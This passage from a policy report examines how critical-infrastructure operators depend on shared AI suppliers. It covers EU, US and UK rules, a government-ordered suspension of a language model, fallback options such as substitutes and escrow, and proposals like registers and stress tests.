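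Zhou's own hospital is a small example of complete reversal. It tried colonoscopy AI for three months, found no significant improvement and stopped using it. This was easy because the trial was short and the doctors had never stopped doing the examinations themselves.

Whether correction comes in time depends on how often failures occur and how quickly skills disappear. If the company that loses 15% of its planners a year had a serious failure after three years, 61% of its planners would have experience of planning by hand. After 15 years, only 9% would. More reliable software makes failures rarer, so the company loses more of this experience before one occurs. Regular drills would prevent much of that loss, because new planners would learn the manual method.

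## Who is responsible for AI systems that many operators share?

A drill tests whether one company can cope without its software, but several companies may lose theirs on the same day. Suppose ten food wholesalers each deliver 100 lorry-loads a day and could deliver up to 112. If one stops completely, the other nine can deliver 108 extra loads, which covers the loss. If all ten use the same ordering software and its failure cuts each one's deliveries by 30%, shops receive 300 fewer loads a day and no wholesaler can help another.

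Each wholesaler might have a recovery plan that relies on help from its rivals. A regulator who read the ten plans separately could approve them all, because the problem is visible only when someone compares them, and few rules require anyone to do that. The law mostly holds each operator responsible for its own service, while the supplier is responsible to each customer under a contract that often limits the damages it must pay.

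### Which AI the EU counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include "safety components" in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but the list does not include food supply.

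McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions that must all hold for AI in critical infrastructure to count as high-risk. The AI must be intended as a safety component, it must help to run one of the listed services, and its user must be a company designated as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same product can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. An operator does not have to tell its supplier that it has been designated, though it can demand compliance when it buys the product.

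Most forecasting tools do not meet the first condition. In the European Commission's draft examples, an AI system that forecasts energy demand to optimise a grid is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. Software that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is a harder case. The Commission accepts that its errors could mislead market players and affect grid stability, but does not class it as high-risk because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

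The Commission also leaves out a tool that warns the control room of a coming outage, because the warning is only one of several precautions and the operator decides what to do. This reasoning applies only as long as the operator keeps the other precautions.

The draft dates from May 2026, and the law changed in July. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety always is. A supplier could therefore argue that its demand forecast is only an optimisation tool, while a regulator could argue that it is a safety component, citing a freezing evening when a low forecast had left slow-starting plants switched off.

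The supplier probably has the better argument for now, because the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) favour it. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software.

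Even a broad interpretation of "safety component" would address dependence poorly. Recital 55 of the AI Act describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as a fire alarm in a data centre. The more a grid needs a forecast to run, therefore, the less the forecast resembles a safety component. High-risk status would also apply to each product separately, so a supplier with forty grid customers would have much the same duties as a supplier with one.

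The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The EU blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. Engineers often retrain forecasting models. If retraining doesn't count as a significant change, a private grid company could install a model in November 2027 and keep it outside these rules for years.

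### NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive

Two EU directives of 2022 apply whether or not a system contains AI, and both cover parts of the food industry. One of them, the cybersecurity directive NIS2, requires medium-sized and large companies in energy, transport, food and other sectors to manage risks from their direct suppliers and to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Cloud companies, data centres and managed service providers, which run other companies' IT, have their own duties. In the food sector, NIS2 covers wholesalers and industrial producers, and in road transport it covers traffic authorities but not ordinary hauliers.

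The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers other hazards, such as floods and sabotage. Companies that governments designate under the directive must assess their risks and plan how to recover, including through alternative supply chains. Governments must also assess how far one sector depends on another. This assessment comes closest to considering the ten wholesalers' plans together.

The Dutch version of NIS2, in force since 15 August 2026, shows a weakness in rules written for cyberattacks. The Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026) explains that for digital companies, a reportable incident may be one that makes a service unavailable for 20 or 30 minutes, or one in which a suspected malicious act compromises data. If a forecasting company mistakenly sent all its customers the same wrong forecast on time, the incident would meet neither test.

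Dutch ministries can also bring a company under the law if it is the country's only provider of an essential service. A vendor with 60% of the market would not qualify on that ground, but a ministry could still include it if a disruption might seriously affect public safety, security or health.

### The American approach

Companies that run the main electricity grid in the United States must follow NERC's reliability standards. The standards mostly specify results and let operators choose the software. For example, transmission operators must assess the condition of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and must be able to restore a failed control centre's functions elsewhere within two hours. These rules already require operators to keep working when a tool fails, which is much of what a rule about AI would require.

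The standards apply to suppliers only indirectly. NERC's supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires operators to plan for risks from the vendors of their more important control systems, including how a vendor will tell them about security incidents. But when NERC checks whether an operator has carried out its plan, it does not assess the contract's terms or the vendor's performance, so a utility can comply even if its vendor never reports an incident.

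Federal guidance on AI is voluntary. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework that divides responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had created the advisory board behind the framework. Because the framework was never binding, the revocation mainly removed political support for it.

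The same order had required federal agencies to assess AI risks in each infrastructure sector every year. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that none of the first assessments measured both how much harm a failure could do and how likely it was. An agency needs both to rank risks. For example, a failure that costs $1 billion once in 1,000 years averages $1 million a year, which is less than the $4 million a year from a failure that costs $20 million every five years. The revocation also ended the order's requirement to repeat the assessments.

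The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the federal standards institute, recommends contingency plans for failures of high-risk AI supplied by other companies. Guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 advises operators to press vendors to disclose the AI in their products. Following this advice would make each operator safer, but it would not show how many utilities were relying on the same contingency plan.

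### How finance supervises shared suppliers

Banks also depend on a few technology companies, and financial regulators have gone further in supervising these suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, each financial company keeps a register of its technology contracts. European supervisors combine the registers and identify suppliers whose failure would affect many companies and which would be hard to replace. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

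A lead supervisor can then inspect the supplier and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier that withholds information, but it cannot directly force the supplier to follow its recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service, which would cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent.

Under DORA, contracts for services that support an important function must also set notice periods and require the supplier to keep providing the service while the customer switches to another supplier. Britain has had a similar regime for "critical third parties" in finance since January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers the regime covers, and those suppliers must report incidents, test their resilience and prepare for an orderly end to their services.

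This approach could work in the electricity sector, where operators already answer to specialist regulators. It would be harder to apply in the food sector, where many companies have never had to tell a regulator what software they use or how they would keep supplying shops without it.

### Whether Britain will extend the model

Britain's existing cyber regulations cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, according to a government speech published by Westminster Brief. Food is not among them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would let the authorities designate critical suppliers to companies in the regulated sectors, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The bill would therefore extend part of the financial model to energy but apparently not to food.

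The Bill also covers data centres, managed service providers and "large load controllers", which are companies that can remotely control large amounts of electricity demand from car chargers, batteries, heat pumps and similar devices. This last category includes one of the few uses in which learned models already act alone.

The minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the critical-supplier provisions can also cover smaller companies, and that size is an imperfect measure of risk, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026). A company with 30 employees might produce the forecasts for most of a country's wind farms.

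It is too early to say whether such a company would qualify, because RPC's *Cyber_Bytes* reports that the criteria and duties for critical suppliers will come in later regulations. Lord Birt has proposed an amendment, published by the UK Parliament, that would define companies that create, distribute or support software as digital service providers. The proposal suggests he thinks the current definition leaves out ordinary software vendors.

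A vendor that supplied only supermarkets, which are among Blue Yonder's customers, would probably not be a critical supplier, because supermarkets are outside the regulated sectors. The Bill might still cover it as a managed service provider, in which case it would have to report a ransomware attack under the 24/72-hour reporting regime described in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026). Either way, the Bill would not require supermarkets to show that they could manage without the vendor.

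The Bill was at report stage in the House of Lords, one of its last stages, when Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* described it, so these provisions may change. Like NIS2, it is a cybersecurity law, so it would be more useful after an attack on a shared forecasting service than after a heatwave that made the service's forecasts wrong for every customer.

### When a developer withdraws a model

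On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to bar foreign nationals from its newest language models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to disable both for all customers, while its other models kept working. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check every user's nationality.

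The government acted after Amazon researchers described a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic argued that the weakness was too narrow to justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. It added a filter that blocks the technique, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

Neither Anthropic's statement nor The Tech Portal's account mentions any disruption to electricity, food or freight. A large disruption is unlikely to have occurred, because operators still make little use of language models to run these systems. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a supplier can withdraw a model than of what would happen to an operator that relied on it.

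OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would pause tool-using inference, in which a model operates other software, for its most capable models. Press reports described this mainly as a pause in training, so it may not have affected customers. A similar pause in a commercial service could stop a planning assistant from fetching stock figures or placing orders, while still letting it answer questions.

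An operator can work out how much warning it would need:

*notice needed = time to bring in a substitute − time the fallback can last*

Suppose a haulage company uses a language model to read customers' orders and book lorries. Staff can do this by hand for five days before the backlog becomes unmanageable, and testing a different model takes 30 days, so the company needs 25 days' notice before its model becomes unavailable. If it got no notice and the model was unavailable for 18 days, service would worsen for 13 days.

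A duty to give notice would help when a supplier retires an old model for commercial reasons, but it would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order immediately. The AI Act may also require suppliers to act quickly, since the developer of a high-risk system that breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. In emergencies, requiring governments to consider infrastructure before they act would be more useful than requiring suppliers to give notice.

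The American government made such an exception late. GovConWire reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but only days before Fable 5 returned for everyone. If Anthropic had already kept a list of verified operators, the government could have exempted them on the first day. Foreign operators would still have needed a fallback, because the order targeted foreign users.

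On 16 June, four days after the suspension began, British MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on risks from foreign interference and dependence on foreign technology, according to Vaz in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Townsend (2026), in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*, reports late amendments to the Bill that would let ministers restrict technology suppliers they consider risky. These restrictions could themselves cause sudden withdrawals, and operators would need time to replace a banned supplier.

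### Substitutes and stored copies

The quickest substitute is often another model from the same supplier. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, and its new filter now sends blocked requests to one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. This doesn't help if the whole supplier fails, so an operator that must switch quickly also needs a model from another company. It could send that model 5% of its routine work to check every day that the answers are still acceptable.

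Substitutes for large language models may also run short when many customers need them at once. Suppose one supplier handles 60% of an industry's requests, and another handles 40% and has the computing capacity for 44%. If the first supplier fails, the second can take on only a fifteenth of its requests. Even so, every customer's plan to switch might have passed a test on an ordinary day. Forecasting models are much smaller, so computing capacity matters less for them, but each substitute has to be fitted to local data in advance.

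In escrow, an independent company holds a copy of the software and releases it if the supplier can no longer provide the service. For a learned model, the copy must include the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the program that runs them, and instructions for preparing the data. An operator could run a small forecasting model from this copy on its own computers. But a large language model needs expensive specialised hardware, and its developer would be reluctant to hand over the weights.

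| Why the model stops | Notice | Tested substitute | Escrow copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier retires it | Useful | Useful | Useful for a limited time |
| Supplier goes bankrupt | Often too short | Useful | Useful |
| Attack on the supplier | None | Useful if it runs on other computers | Useful if the attacker has not altered it |
| Government order | Possibly none | Useful if the order does not cover it | Probably illegal to use |
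| Developer finds it dangerous | Short | Useful | Unsafe to use |

A tested substitute helps in every row of the table, but the operator has to pay for it every year. An escrow copy loses accuracy as conditions change, because nobody retrains it. For a forecasting model, the cheapest substitute may be the older statistical method, if the operator still has enough reserves or stock to rely on it.

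### Weighing the proposals

A register of AI use is the cheapest proposal, and the reports that New York utilities file twice a year are a first step towards one. To reveal where one fault could affect many operators at once, each entry would need to name the task, the supplier, the underlying model, the cloud region and the fallback. These details would help an attacker choose a target, so regulators would have to keep them confidential.

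Incident reports could reveal shared faults that no single operator would notice. If ten utilities each have two unusually bad forecasts in a year, none of them learns much. But a regulator who sees that all ten had them on the same two days would look for a common cause. Existing American rules miss most of these cases because NERC's event-reporting standard mainly covers events such as large losses of supply or the loss of a control centre's functions, and reserves can absorb a bad forecast before it causes anything that serious.

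Mandatory reports could also produce more paperwork than anyone reads, but a high threshold would limit the number. If utilities had to report only errors more than three times the typical size, a daily forecast whose errors followed a bell curve would produce about one report a year, and somewhat more in practice. Britain's government proposed an amendment on 19 October 2026 to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment would be more useful for infrastructure if it also covered errors that no attacker caused.

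In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. This could speed up the move from pilot to full use and expose faults before they affect customers. But a sandbox usually tests one company's product at a time, so it would not show what happens when many companies depend on the same product.

A concentration limit would reduce the number of operators that one failure could affect. According to Hansard, MPs discussed an amendment in February 2026 that would have required each managed service provider to keep its number of customers in a sector below a "critical risk threshold". Counting customers is a crude measure, because a vendor with two large supermarket chains may matter more than one with a hundred village shops. A limit on vendors also wouldn't protect operators from a cloud outage if the permitted vendors all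 used the same cloud region.

Limits can also make forecasts worse. In the earlier example of ten grid operators with one shared model, the combined error was 634 MW. Suppose a limit moved five of them to a second model with a typical error of 90 MW instead of 70 MW, and the errors of operators using the same model kept their correlation of 0.8. If the correlation between the two models' errors were 0.5, the combined error would rise to 656 MW. If it were 0.2, the combined error would fall to 580 MW. A regulator would need to know these correlations to tell whether a limit would help.

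Stress tests that assume a vendor's service is unavailable most directly address the ten wholesalers' problem. A regulator could ask all of the vendor's customers, if the service stopped at 6 a.m., what each would deliver that day and whose help it would need. Combining the answers would show whether several companies were counting on the same spare lorries. The customers could do this on paper without putting deliveries at risk, although that would not prove that staff could carry out the plans. The regulator would first need a register to know which companies to include.

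Companies can reasonably object that such rules would delay useful software. Suppose a better forecast would save a grid £10 million a year, and an approval process delays it by six months, losing £5 million in savings. If a major blackout would cost £500 million, the process is worth the delay only if it reduces the chance of one by more than one percentage point over the model's lifetime. That reduction would be hard to achieve for a forecast that staff treat as advice, but it is plausible for software that can disconnect customers. Registers and paper exercises avoid the delay because the software can stay in use while regulators learn about it.

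The objection that new rules would duplicate old ones is strongest for electricity. NERC already requires backup functions and regular grid assessments, so a separate AI rule about fallbacks could mean two sets of documents for the same plan. It would be simpler to add the loss of a shared supplier to the emergencies that grid operators already rehearse. In Britain, supermarkets are outside both the current cyber regulations and, apparently, the new Bill's list of sectors, so a new rule would duplicate much less. The government would first have to decide which regulator should run the test.
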